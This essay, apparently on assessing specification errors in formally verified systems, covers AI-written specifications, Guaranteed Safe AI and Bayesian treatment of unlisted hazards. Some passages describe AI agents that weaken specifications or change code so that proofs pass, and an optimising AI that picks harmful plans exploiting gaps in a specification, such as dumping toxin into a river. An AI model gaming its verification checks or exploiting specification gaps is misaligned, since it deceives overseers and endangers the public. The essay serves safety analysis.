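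These proofs could supply a large group of similar specifications that anyone can keep checking, which the older record lacks. Suppose researchers ran all 239 programs on real RISC-V machines for a year and none crashed on an input the proofs cover. If the specifications were independent, the researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than 1.3% of them had errors that this much running would expose. But all 239 rely on the same model of the processor and operating system, so as evidence about that model they are closer to one case than to 239.

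Google DeepMind divided the labour differently in its work on the messaging app Signal. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), by Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, a person guides the agent that writes the specifications, and other agents then search for proofs of the approved version. The result was about 6.5 million lines of proof that rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics. Any specification error has to be in those 26,000 lines, which a person could read, given enough time.

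### Do people and models belong in one class?

Under Salmon's rule, an assessor should separate human authors from AI authors only if their error rates differ. To find out, researchers would have to give both the same English descriptions and search the resulting specifications equally hard for errors. The existing counts can't replace that comparison. Four of the five weak specifications in the MutDafny sample came from language models, but the sample was small. The eleven whole systems were much larger than the exercises researchers usually test models on.

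There is some reason to expect a difference, more because AI reduces the work of proving than because of the author's skill. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the point seems right. When a proof took years, the people writing it spent those years working with the specification, and a failed proof attempt often led them to a mistake in it. An agent that may edit both the program and the specification can get past a failed proof by changing whichever is easier. Fan and colleagues allowed their models to edit both, and 9% of the outputs contained a program that no longer did what the original did, or didn't compile.

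Making proofs easier could also improve specifications. An engineer could follow Rushby's advice and test the pressure controller's specification by having an AI prover try to prove thousands of theorems that should follow from it. One such theorem is "if the reading stays at 90 bar, the plant shuts down", which would fail under the swapped rule. Whether AI raises or lowers the error rate may depend mostly on whether people use the saved effort for such tests.

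Until someone compares the error rates of human-written and AI-written specifications, partial pooling with a modest weight on the human rate seems better than merging the two classes or discarding the human record. Results from AI-written specifications would then change the estimate.

### Twenty thousand specifications by one author

There could be more of those results than any human record contains. Yan and colleagues assembled 20,000 Dafny functions, and a single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, annotated all of them. Most began as Python programs, which the model translated and gave specifications. It had up to ten attempts to repair whatever the verifier rejected. People only designed the templates and spot-checked the results. If engineers examined all 20,000 specifications and found 1% of them wrong, they would know that model's error rate on such functions to within about 0.14 percentage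 points.

But the next specification will probably come from a different model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available when Fan and colleagues wanted to run a follow-up check, so they substituted Claude Haiku 4.5. To predict how a new model will do, an assessor needs to know how much models differ, and a huge sample from one of them is no help with that. Suppose that the errors in any two specifications by the same model have correlation ρ. For estimating the average error rate across models, n specifications from one model are then worth only

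n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Fan and colleagues' results give a rough idea of ρ. Gemini weakened 17 contracts, Claude 43 and GPT-4o 56, nearly all of them from the 303 English descriptions that each model received. That implies a ρ of about 0.035, at which 20,000 specifications from one model are worth about 28 independent ones, and a million would be worth no more than 29. A hundred specifications from each of 20 models would be worth about 450. Three models are far too few to settle the value of ρ, but the lesson survives if it is much smaller. At 0.001, the 20,000 would still be worth fewer than 1,000.

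The practical answer is to give every new model the same set of tasks and have people check a sample of the specifications it writes. The tasks have to be new because a model may have seen published ones during training. Fan and colleagues wrote ten new programs for this reason.

A common author also changes how errors are distributed across projects. Suppose that one model writes the controller specifications for 100 chemical plants, and that each specification has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one specification is wrong and almost no chance that more than five are. If the only possible error is one the model makes every time, such as not providing for a failed sensor, there is a 99% chance that all 100 are right and a 1% chance that all 100 are wrong. Each plant's owner faces a 1% risk in both cases, but the risk differs for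 a regulator who licenses all the plants or an insurer who covers them all.

Such habits also weaken cross-checks. Yan and colleagues suggest translating the user's request and the program into formal statements separately, then proving the two equivalent. This would catch a program that doesn't do what the user asked. But if the same model makes both translations, it may misread an ambiguous word the same way twice, and the proof will still succeed. Their training data carries a related risk, because the model wrote each specification for a program that already existed. A specification drawn from the code can copy the code's mistakes, as Baumann and colleagues warned about human engineers.

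A model can also pick up habits from another model's output during training. Yan and colleagues trained their small models first on Claude's specifications, so an assessor who counted those models as separate authors might be counting one author several times. Shared authorship also matters for Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel argument. If one model wrote both the specification for the verified channel and the code for the tested channel, the same misunderstanding could affect both, and the term for common faults would have to be larger than for two separate teams.

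### A specification of harm

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the much more ambitious proposal that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. These guarantees have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

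The pressure controller's specification mentions a sensor reading and a shutdown signal. If an AI ran the whole plant, its safety specification would have to define unacceptable effects on workers, neighbours and the river, and the world model would have to predict how the AI's instructions lead to them. In Jackson's terms, this safety specification is a requirement, and the world model contains the assumptions that connect it to the machine. Rushby left wrong requirements out of his budget, and the researchers who searched verified systems had almost no way of finding them. So even a complete record of past specification errors would omit the errors that matter most here.

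Past systems also differ from a capable AI in how they encounter gaps in the specification. The controller with no clause for a dead sensor is in danger only when a sensor happens to die, whereas a capable AI chooses among plans and may choose one *because* of the gap. Suppose one plan in a million causes harm the specification fails to forbid, and such plans score slightly better than the rest on whatever the AI is trying to achieve. A system that picked at random a plan that met the specification would almost never cause that harm, but one that compared ten million such plans and took the best would cause it more than 99.99% of the time. Years of failure-free operation by systems that don't search for plans are therefore poor evidence about one that does.

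Critics have concentrated on the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about a model, not the world itself, and that the most worrying threats involve things nobody can model accurately enough, such as the human body. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, answered critics in a post in January 2025. Dickson's first point is already part of the framework, whose guarantees are relative to a world model. How far the second applies depends on what the AI is for. When the paper came out, Dalrymple was already directing a programme at ARIA, a British government research funder, that looked for applications in particular domains such as energy, where engineers have good models of the equipment.

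### The parts that do have precedents

That choice of applications suggests that the past record is still useful here, because an AI that runs a chemical plant will have some familiar parts. It will include a program that reads incoming data, for which the 239 test programs and lean-zip are fair comparisons. It will probably have a pressure controller, and it may send encrypted messages, as Signal does. The past record also covers connections between verified and unverified parts. Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs in or around such connections.

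An assessor could estimate the probability of error in each part from its own reference class, then add the results to get an upper limit on the probability that at least one part is wrong. Suppose the figures are 1% for the data reader, 4% for the encryption, 20% for the controller and u for the definition of harm together with the world model. The probability that at least one part is wrong is then at most 25% + u, and at least the larger of 20% and u. An assessor could therefore use the precedents to reject a claim of 1 in 10,000 for the whole system, but not to confirm any such claim, because the record puts no upper limit on u. The nearest class for u is probably wrong requirements in safety-critical systems of all kinds, verified or not, for which Rushby gives a ranking but no rate.

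The engineers can do better by changing the design so that less depends on u. They could let the AI run the plant but allow the old, simple controller to shut the plant down, using its own sensor and settings that the AI cannot change. The claim that the vessel will not burst would then rest mainly on a familiar kind of specification, so an assessor could use the past record for such specifications, with all its weaknesses. The controller would not prevent harm that doesn't affect the pressure. For example, if the AI increased profit by releasing a toxic by-product into the river at night, the pressure reading would stay at 60 bar and the controller would not shut the plant down.

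## Can "some hazard we have not listed" be given a probability?

Once somebody has thought of poison in the river, engineers can add a clause about it to the specification, but an assessor also has to allow for hazards nobody has thought of. One way is to end the list with "something not listed above" and give that line a share of the probability. Philosophers call this line the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the possibilities listed so far is true. Abner Shimony, a philosopher and physicist, made it part of a theory of scientific inference in 1970. He meant it to keep scientists open-minded about theories they had not yet formulated, but he advised against giving it a number, as Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) report in *New Theory about Old Evidence*.

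Bayes' theorem shows why he was reluctant. Suppose engineers have listed possible explanations H1 to Hn for something they observed, E, and write C for the catch-all. Then

P(H1 given E) = P(E given H1) × P(H1) / [P(E given H1) × P(H1) + … + P(E given Hn) × P(Hn) + P(E given C) × P(C)].

The last product in the brackets multiplies the catch-all's prior, P(C), by its likelihood, P(E given C). The prior is its probability before the evidence, and the likelihood is the probability of seeing this evidence if the truth is something nobody listed. Engineers can work out how probable a listed explanation makes the evidence because it describes a mechanism. The catch-all doesn't, and its likelihood is an average over all the unlisted explanations, weighted by how probable each one is. Nobody can write down those explanations or their weights. Without the catch-all's likelihood, the engineers can't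 update the catch-all. Strictly, they can't update the listed explanations either, because the sum that includes it is the denominator for all of them.

### Five per cent and a clean record

Rival scientific theories exclude one another, but a vessel can face a listed hazard and an unlisted one at the same time. It is simpler for a safety assessor to consider only whether the specification is right or wrong. Exactly one of these must be true, so 95% and 5% are coherent probabilities for them, even if the assessor has no idea what the mistake might be. Justifying the 5% and revising it are harder.

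Suppose that the pressure controller's engineers have dealt with every hazard on their list, so the specification is wrong only if it leaves out an unlisted one. The controller then runs for five years without an incident. If the specification is right, a clean record was certain. If there is an unlisted hazard, the record had some probability L of being clean anyway. The assessor's 5% should become

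0.05 × L / (0.05 × L + 0.95).

| Probability of a clean record despite an unlisted hazard (L) | Probability of an unlisted hazard after the clean record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% |

The same five years either leave the doubt unchanged or reduce it by nine tenths, depending on L, and the assessor cannot determine L from the plant's log.

For a listed hazard, the assessor could calculate L from how often the hazard arises. The chance of 60 clean months is 0.2% if the hazard causes an incident in one month out of ten on average, 55% if it does so in one out of 100, and 94% if it does so in one out of 1,000. An unlisted hazard could have any of these rates. An assessor who thinks it equally likely to be a one-in-ten hazard or a one-in-1,000 hazard gets an L of about 0.47, and five clean years reduce the doubt from 5% to 2.4%. Five more clean years reduce it only to 2.3%,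 because the more frequent hazard would almost certainly have caused an incident in the first five, so nearly all the remaining doubt concerns the rare one.

A cautious assessor can set L to 1, the highest possible probability, and leave the doubt at 5% however long the controller runs. This is usually safe, but it can fail if the unlisted hazard makes the record look better. Suppose a plant with a sound specification has a 20% chance of logging at least one harmless pressure alarm in five years, and the unlisted hazard is a sensor that sticks at a normal reading, so no alarm ever sounds. Five years without an alarm should then raise the doubt from 5% to 6.2%.

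### "Something else"

Statisticians were arguing about this before Shimony. In a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, 1962), George Barnard objected that probabilities add up to one only if the list of hypotheses is complete, and that nobody can ever complete it. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of Bayesian decision theory, answered that anyone can complete a list by adding "something else". He conceded that the probability of a particular observation given "something else" would be vague, but thought "something else" was usually very improbable. His example was the melting point of californium. A scientist who asks for it may overlook the possibility that californium turns straight into gas or softens like glass, but can still calculate how probable each melting point is, given that there is one.

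Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny lands heads if "something else" is true, which nobody could give. Dennis Lindley thought this question was a distraction. He replied that all probabilities are conditional on something, so a statistician can report what follows if nothing new turns up and set aside a little probability in case something does. Barnard agreed that all probabilities are conditional, but said that two are comparable only if they depend on the same assumptions.

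His point matters to a regulator comparing two bids. Suppose one supplier puts the probability of a specification error at 1% and another puts it at 2%, each assuming that its own list of hazards is complete. The first bid looks better, but if the first list has a 10% chance of being incomplete and the second a 1% chance, and an incomplete list always means an error, the total probabilities are 10.9% and 3.0%. Lindley said he would be prepared to bet at conditional odds like the suppliers'. When Barnard objected that nobody knows whether the condition holds, Good, another participant, suggested a bet that would be void if the list turned out to be incomplete. A regulator doesn't have that option, because it can't retrospectively cancel a licence when a hazard turns out to be missing from the list.

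Salmon, who also worked on reference classes, took up the problem again in 1990. He called the catch-all's likelihood "utterly intractable", because working it out would mean predicting the future of science. He proposed comparing the listed hypotheses only with one another. This avoids the problem because the sum in the denominator cancels:

P(H1 given E) / P(H2 given E) = P(E given H1) × P(H1) / [P(E given H2) × P(H2)].

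If the controller's pressure reading jumps, engineers might work out in this way that a sticking valve is four times as probable as a loose wire. That ratio is enough to decide which to inspect first, but it is the same whether the probabilities are 80% and 20%, or 8% and 2% with a 90% chance that the cause is something nobody has listed. Sterpetti and Bertolaso make a similar objection in *The Pursuit of Knowledge and the Problem of the Unconceived Alternatives*. Following Darrell Rowbottom, they argue that how well the evidence supports a hypothesis against its known rivals has no established connection with how close the hypothesis is to the truth. Scientists choosing between two theories may be able to accept that limitation, but an assessor who wants the probability of an unlisted hazard can't, because Salmon's method removes that probability from the calculation.

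### When the catch-all is too small to matter

Savage thought his method workable as long as one could honestly believe that "something else" was improbable. Fitelson and Thomason (2008) show in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* that a low prior is not enough to justify ignoring it.

They imagine an urn containing 10^15 balls. Coin tosses have decided which of 26 theories about the urn is true, giving theory A a prior of about 1/2, theory B about 1/4, and so on down to theory Z, at about 1 in 67 million. If any theory from A to Y is true, one ball is marked Z and all the others are marked with that theory's letter. If theory Z is true, every ball is marked Z. Somebody draws a ball marked Z.

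The Z ball makes theory Z almost certain and lowers the probability of theory A to about 3 in 100 million. (Fitelson and Thomason print 3 in 10 million, apparently a slip.) An assessor who had left out the three least probable theories to save effort would leave A at 1/2, because the Z ball is equally improbable under every theory on the shortened list, even though that list had more than 99.9999% of the initial probability. Fitelson and Thomason conclude that one can ignore unknown theories only if one is certain that no unknown theory explains the evidence, or if at least one known theory makes the evidence reasonably probable.

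Clean operation meets the second condition. A right specification makes a clean record certain or nearly certain, so the calculation with a 5% prior gave an answer between 0% and 5% for every possible L. That range is still far too wide for a target of one in 10,000.

Observing a surprising event does not solve this problem. Suppose the assessor gives an unlisted hazard a probability of 0.1%. One night the pressure rises although every valve is in the right position, which the listed causes would produce only one time in 10,000. If an unlisted hazard would produce this half the time, its probability rises from 0.1% to 83%. If it would do so one time in 100, its probability rises to 9%, and if one time in 10,000, it stays at 0.1%. The new probability therefore depends almost entirely on how likely an unlisted hazard was to produce the event, which nobody can estimate.

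Engineers who saw this happen would presumably stop calculating and look for the cause. If they found a candidate, it would have a mechanism, so they could assign it a likelihood.

### Contaminated test strips

Textbook Bayesian reasoning has no step for adding a new hypothesis. The hypotheses already on the list have all the probability, so a new one starts at zero, and multiplying zero by a likelihood gives zero whatever the evidence is. Wenmackers and Romeijn propose an extension called open-minded Bayesianism and explain it with a story about a food inspector.

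The inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella with a paper strip. She assumes that the strips are reliable, that 1% of dishes are infected in a clean kitchen, and that 20% are in a dirty one. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 1 in 10 billion if the kitchen is clean and 32 in 100,000 if it is dirty, so if she began with even odds, they are now about 3.2 million to one that the kitchen is dirty. But five positives would be strange even in a dirty kitchen, and it occurs to her that the strips may be contaminated.

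Wenmackers and Romeijn propose that she include a catch-all hypothesis from the start, with symbols instead of numbers for its prior and likelihood. While she is only collecting evidence, she can leave it unmentioned and treat all her probabilities as conditional on the truth being on her list. When she thinks of a new hypothesis, she returns to her priors from before the tests and gives it part of the catch-all's prior. If the new hypothesis gets a share p of the probability on the longer list, she multiplies the prior of every old hypothesis by 1 − p, which keeps their ratios the same. She then applies Bayes' theorem again to all the evidence.

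The five positive tests have probability 1 under the new hypothesis that the strips are contaminated. If she gives the three hypotheses equal priors, contaminated strips are now 99.97% probable and a dirty kitchen with good strips is 0.03% probable. The results that had seemed to show that the kitchen was dirty are strong evidence for a hypothesis she formed only after seeing them.

Even the 99.97% is conditional on the longer list being complete. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation of their approach, which makes room for new theories by leaving part of the probability assignment blank. An assessor can use their method to incorporate a new hazard, but it gives a regulator no way to judge how much to worry about the hazards still missing from the list.

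The philosopher John Earman worried that repeated withdrawals from the catch-all would leave too little probability for later theories. Leaving the catch-all blank avoids this objection, because a reserve without a number can't run out. If an assessor instead starts with a reserve of 5% and each newly found hazard takes half of what is left, only 0.16% remains after five discoveries. It seems wrong for the reserve to shrink, since the assessor has more reason to expect a sixth missed hazard once the team has missed five. An assessor who needs a number could raise the reserve after each discovery, treating the discovery as evidence that the list was poor. Wenmackers and Romeijn's method has no step for this, because their model doesn't cover the decision to introduce a new hypothesis.

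Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, found a different problem, which is that an open-minded Bayesian may never settle on the right predictions, whereas a textbook Bayesian whose list includes the truth will do so with probability 1. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and this hypothesis is already on the list. People keep proposing new, false hypotheses, each of which implies that the next toss is certain to be tails, and the assessor gives each one a probability of 15% when it arrives. The assessor's probability for tails will then keep returning to 15% or more and never settle at the correct 10%. The guarantee still holds if people propose only a finite number of new hypotheses.

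Reusing old evidence makes this worse, because somebody who has seen the data can invent a hypothesis to fit it. After nine heads and one tail, a hypothesis that made exactly that sequence certain would rise from a prior probability of 1 in 200 to 11%. Safety engineers run the same risk if they explain every near miss with a hazard designed to fit it. To prevent this, Sterkenburg and de Heide treat each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the assessor did, so that only later evidence can count in its favour.

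Their repair would also rule out the inspector's reasoning, because the five positive tests would no longer support the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated. She would have to collect new evidence, for example by dipping a fresh strip in clean water. Collecting new evidence is a good habit for most engineering hazards anyway, but it doesn't help when the only evidence is an accident that nobody wants to repeat.

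### One new hazard

Awareness growth means coming to consider a possibility one had not considered before. Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule that old hypotheses should keep their probability ratios when this happens is known as Reverse Bayesianism, a name that comes from the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. Philosophers disagree about the rule. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* lists Richard Bradley among its defenders and Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson among those who reject it.

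The pressure controller is an example of where the rule works. One night the controller opened a vent, but the pressure reading did not fall. The assessor had given the vent's valve a 1% chance of being defective. With a defective valve, the reading would certainly stay flat, and the assessor thought it would stay flat one time in 1,000 with a good valve. After that night, the probability that the valve is defective is 91%. The assessor also gives the backup power supply a 2% chance of being defective, based on the maker's figures, so the valve is about 45 times as likely to be defective as the power supply.

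Now a chemist points out that a new cleaning fluid could react with the vessel's contents. Nobody had thought of this, but it has no bearing on the flat reading or the maker's figures, so the valve should stay at 91% and the power supply at 2%. The new hazard's probability comes entirely out of the catch-all.

Suppose that the newly found hazard is instead a sensor that can freeze in cold weather and go on reporting its last value. The assessor thinks there was a 5% chance of this on the night in question, whatever the state of the valve. A flat reading is no longer such good evidence against the valve, because a frozen sensor would produce one too. With a good valve, the probability of a flat reading is now 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, and the probability that the valve is defective is

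0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.051) = 17%.

The power supply is still at 2%, so the ratio has dropped from 45 to about 8. To keep the ratio at 45, the assessor would have to cut the power supply's figure below 0.4%, although nobody has learned anything new about power supplies.

The inspector's case has the same feature. Wenmackers and Romeijn keep the odds between their two original hypotheses at 3.2 million to one. This is correct as they define the hypotheses, because each is a set of probabilities for test results that assumes good strips. But the inspector wants to know whether the kitchen is clean, and if the strips are contaminated, her results are no evidence either way. If contamination is equally likely in clean and dirty kitchens, the odds that this one is dirty fall from 3.2 million to one to very nearly even.

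An assessor can therefore keep the ratio between two old hypotheses if the new possibility gives no reason to change their relative priors and does not affect how well the old evidence distinguishes between them. The chemist's discovery meets both conditions, but the frozen sensor fails the second. In his thesis on awareness growth, *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, Romanovskiy (2022) also concludes that the rule has exceptions, though he thinks it still has a place in a more general procedure. He is sympathetic to Michael Strevens's suggestion that people keep a record of everything they have learned and, when a new possibility appears, rewrite the list, choose new priors and reapply Bayes' theorem to the whole record.

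Strevens's procedure gives the right answer for the frozen sensor, and a plant with a good log could follow it. Its weakness is that the people choosing the new priors already know the evidence. An engineer who wants the valve to be sound can give the frozen sensor a prior of 20% instead of 5%, which lowers the probability that the valve is defective to under 5%.

### Books that are neither novels nor poems

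De Canson thinks that philosophers have been too quick to reject the catch-all. As she presents their argument, nobody knows what the catch-all contains, so nobody can tell how it relates to the evidence. There is therefore no principled way to give it a probability, and theories that require one should be rejected. She denies that not knowing what the catch-all contains means we can't tell how it relates to the evidence.

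In her example, someone receives a wrapped book and can think of only two kinds, novels and poetry collections. If the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to expect something else, without being able to say what. She adds that ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to assess. If a physicist tells a layperson that the main candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity, the layperson understands neither any better than "some other theory". Some probabilities are harder to assign than others, and if people refused to assign one whenever a proposition's relation to the evidence was unclear, they would have to give up much of what they use Bayesian methods for.

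She also argues that anyone who accepts the standard rules needs a catch-all. Someone who assigns probabilities to "novel" and "poems", knowing that there are other kinds of book, has assigned the remainder to "neither". On her view, awareness growth divides a possibility more finely. When the recipient learns that short stories exist, "neither" splits into "short stories" and "something else", which together have the same probability that "neither" had.

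The prior has a good defence, because an assessor can have reasons to give an unlisted hazard a high probability without knowing what the hazard is. For example, the assessor may know that the engineers wrote the specification in a week, never visited the plant and missed something on each of their last two projects.

The defence is less convincing for the likelihood. Suppose the wrapped book weighs two kilograms. To learn anything from its weight, the recipient needs to know how often books that are neither novels nor poems weigh that much, and knowing the friend's taste for experiments doesn't help much with that. Romanovskiy similarly concludes that giving the catch-all a prior looks very difficult but is not demonstrably impossible, and that its likelihood is at least sometimes impossible to determine.

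Assessors of hazards may be slightly better off. Engineers most easily think of hazards that have already caused trouble somewhere, so the ones missing from a careful list are probably rare. That would put L, the chance of a clean record despite an unlisted hazard, closer to 1 than to 0.1. A few clean years would then barely lower the 5% prior, and the assessor's final figure would depend mostly on the justification for that prior.

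Splitting the catch-all can also make part of it easier to assess. Romanovskiy describes a proposal by Leah Henderson and colleagues in which general theories generate more specific ones, so scientists need not list the specific ones in advance. Engineers could similarly divide "unlisted hazard" into "unlisted sensor fault", "unlisted chemical reaction" and "something else still". Maintenance records might show how long unfamiliar sensor faults usually take to be discovered, which would give a rough likelihood for the first category. But Henderson and colleagues restrict their method to inquiries whose general categories are known and fixed, and the last category still has no likelihood.

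Sterpetti and Bertolaso would say that none of these figures is objective. The six possible results of throwing a die are known, so each can have an objective probability. In most scientific work nobody knows all the possibilities, and Sterpetti and Bertolaso argue that people should then judge a hypothesis by its plausibility, the balance of reasons for and against it. They don't think plausibility obeys the laws of probability. They also point out that calculating probabilities requires first choosing a framework. Justifying that choice with another probability would require another framework, so at some point people have to rely on reasons of another kind.

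The argument about frameworks is sound, and it applies to the assessor who decided to divide the possibilities into "right" and "wrong". But its standard for objectivity is very strict. A life insurer can know what share of 60-year-olds die within a year by counting deaths, without listing every possible cause, including diseases that no doctor has yet described. In the same way, an assessor could support the 5% with a count of specifications that later turned out to have missed a hazard, although omissions can go unnoticed, so this count is much more likely to be incomplete than a count of deaths.

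Sterpetti and Bertolaso accept that estimated probabilities can work well enough in practice, so their argument is mainly a reason not to present the 5% as a measurement. An assessor without a count could give a range instead, which de Canson considers worth exploring for catch-alls. If the prior is between 1% and 10%, and L could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the probability of an unlisted hazard after five clean years is between 0% and 10%. A regulator whose target is one in 10,000 could not license the controller on that range, and would also want a reason for capping the prior at 10%.

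## Does the history of missed possibilities show that hazard lists are incomplete?

One source for a prior is the record of how often careful people have wrongly thought a list complete. In *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued from the history of science that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence as well as the ones they accepted, and that today's scientists are probably in the same position. If his argument also applies to hazards, a 10% cap on the chance of an unlisted hazard looks much too low.

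### Darwin's gemmules

Stanford's later version, in the book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), concerns eliminative inference, in which someone lists the possible explanations, rules out all but one and accepts the one that remains. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, sets it out in three steps:

1. Past scientists typically failed to conceive of alternatives to their favourite successful theories.
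2. So present scientists are failing to conceive of alternatives to theirs.
3. So nobody should believe the best present theories insofar as they rest on elimination.

Stanford counts only serious alternatives, which excludes evil demons and similar fantasies. He treats an alternative as serious if scientists later accepted it.

One of his main cases, which he also discusses in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2006), is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin proposed that every cell throws off tiny particles called gemmules, which circulate, multiply, gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring, where they direct growth. The theory explained why children resemble their parents, how some animals regrow lost limbs, and why a trait can skip generations. Darwin publicly called it provisional, but he told a friend he felt sure that if it were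 now "stillborn", it would one day reappear under another name.

On this theory, features of the parent's body cause features of the child's. Darwin did not consider that both might have a common cause in hereditary material that passes down the generations, as they do in modern genetics. According to Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, he failed to grasp how serious this alternative was even when his cousin Francis Galton proposed a theory of that kind. Galton and August Weismann, the other two scientists Stanford studies closely, also missed possibilities. Weismann, for example, never conceived that specialised cells could each keep a full copy of the hereditary information.

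But Darwin's colleagues mostly rejected gemmules. Novick and Scholl describe a review by George Henry Lewes, who granted that the theory explained much but objected that every part of it was an inference. He and other critics wanted independent evidence that gemmules existed and could do what Darwin said. They didn't need to think of genetics to see that Darwin had too little evidence, so a community can sometimes avoid accepting a wrong theory even when nobody in it has conceived of the right one.

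### How far the argument reaches

Stanford accepts that some lists are complete. If one of five people in an isolated house must be the murderer and evidence clears four, a detective can reasonably accuse the fifth. Magnus therefore reads Stanford's argument as applying only to conclusions that scientists reached by elimination without good reason to think they had considered every serious possibility.

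He thinks a broader argument, against most of science, fails because it would require the missing theories to have been as well supported at the time as the accepted ones. In 1785 physicists had observed only objects that moved too slowly for relativity to make a noticeable difference, so their observations were compatible with it. But by the standards of the day, relativity would have seemed as far-fetched as the idea that we live in a computer simulation, so physicists could reasonably have preferred Newton's theory.

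Some critics say the argument adds nothing to older ones. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, attribute this view to Juha Saatsi, who thinks the argument relies on the familiar observation that most past theories turned out to be false. Magnus answers that this argument is about the people who produce theories rather than the theories themselves. Showing that present theories are much better tested than past ones would not show that present scientists are any better at thinking of alternatives. He adds that, even without the history, we should expect scientists to miss alternatives, because people can consider only a handful of possibilities at a time and a research community works by leaving its shared assumptions unquestioned.

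Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, grants that individual scientists are bad at noticing alternatives. It doesn't follow that there are any left to notice, just as people's failure to spot tigers doesn't show that there are usually tigers about. Suppose five teams independently review a plant, and each has an even chance of finding any given hazard missing from the plant's list. If four hazards were missing at the start, there is an 88% chance that the teams together find them all. If 400 were missing, the chance is about three in a million. The reviewers are equally unreliable in both cases, so a record of their individual failures can't show whether any hazards are still missing.

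Ruhmkorff also objects to Stanford's sample. Stanford chose theories that later scientists had replaced, so each case was almost certain to include a missed alternative. Darwin, Galton and Weismann were all explaining the same phenomena, and at most one theory in such a series can count as true today. Ruhmkorff concludes that the effective sample size is one.

Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith have pointed out that a large community may find what each of its members would miss. *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (Stanford 2015) replies that modern scientific communities are worse at this than earlier ones. Before the middle of the nineteenth century, most researchers had private means or a patron and could pursue eccentric ideas. Their successors need the approval of colleagues to get jobs, grants and publications. Stanford cites an experiment in which referees rated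 a paper's methods more highly when its results agreed with their own presumed views. The experiment is reasonable evidence that peer review favours orthodoxy, but it doesn't show that this effect outweighs the enormous growth in the number of people looking for alternatives.

In a later paper, *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, Ruhmkorff argues that nobody can tell where Stanford's argument applies. The argument isn't supposed to apply to lists that people really can complete, but we can't identify those lists by whether they seem complete, because the scientists in the historical cases thought theirs were. History is a poor guide too, because modern genetics, for example, is so unlike the nineteenth-century study of heredity that failures in one may be weak evidence about the other.

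He adds that a list can be complete and still useless if one of its entries is as vague as the catch-all. Chemical engineers face this problem when they use HAZOP, a common hazard analysis method. A team goes through the plant part by part and applies guide words such as "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than" to quantities such as flow and pressure. "More pressure" covers every cause of high pressure, including ones nobody has thought of. That helps if the plant has a defence against high pressure in general, but otherwise the team still has to think of the causes.

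### Ducks, tides and blind trials

In *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, Rowbottom drops the inference from past to present and instead challenges anyone who is confident in a theory to explain why no unlisted alternative would change the result. The explanation is needed because the theory's support depends partly on the catch-all's likelihood.

He then extends the challenge from theories to descriptions of evidence. In one of his examples, a virus wiped out rabbits in ancient times, and archaeologists in 1850 have never heard of rabbits. They find murals in Spain that show an animal with two long projections on its head, and record them as pictures of ducks. Both their theory about sacred ducks and their description of the evidence are wrong. A plant's log can have the same fault. If nobody has thought of frozen sensors, an operator may record each one as a stuck valve,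 and an analyst who later reads the log for new hazards will find only reports of stuck valves.

Scientists can also miss important models. According to a history that Rowbottom quotes, Newton's theory of gravity explained so much about the tides that British scientists in the eighteenth century saw little point in studying them further. They assumed that the remaining details were a matter of measuring coastlines and sea floors, but some of the relevant kinds of wave were still unknown. Experiments can also go unconceived for a long time. Blind trials were possible for centuries before the first recorded one, in the 1780s.

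For a verified system, the extension to models is probably the most important. If the model of the pressure controller has no variable for temperature, the proof can't reveal a hazard that depends on temperature.

### The argument rebuilt for hazards

Stanford's argument can be restated for the pressure controller:

1. People who analysed past systems typically missed some way for the system to fail in actual use.
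2. The controller's analysts are no better at this than their predecessors were.
3. So their list probably lacks a hazard too, and a claim of safety that rests only on having dealt with everything on the list is unjustified.

A claim of that kind is an eliminative inference, so the argument applies to it even on Magnus's narrow reading. In one respect, the argument is stronger for hazards than for theories. An unconceived theory threatens an accepted one only if the evidence supports both about equally well, but an unconceived hazard is a threat as long as it is real. Physicists in 1785 could reasonably ignore relativity, but a vessel can burst even if no sensible engineer would have listed the cause.

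The argument is weaker in another respect, because engineers can guard against a hazard without thinking of it. The controller shuts the plant down when the pressure reading passes 80 bar, so it will respond if a new cleaning fluid reacts with the contents and pushes the reading past that limit, even though nobody listed the fluid. An inspector who fills the vessel with water every year and pumps it up to 100 bar learns whether it still holds, without listing everything that might have weakened it. This resembles what Lewes asked of Darwin, which was direct evidence instead of an argument that nothing else would explain the facts. The missed hazards that matter are the ones that get past these defences, such as a fluid that also corrodes the sensor.

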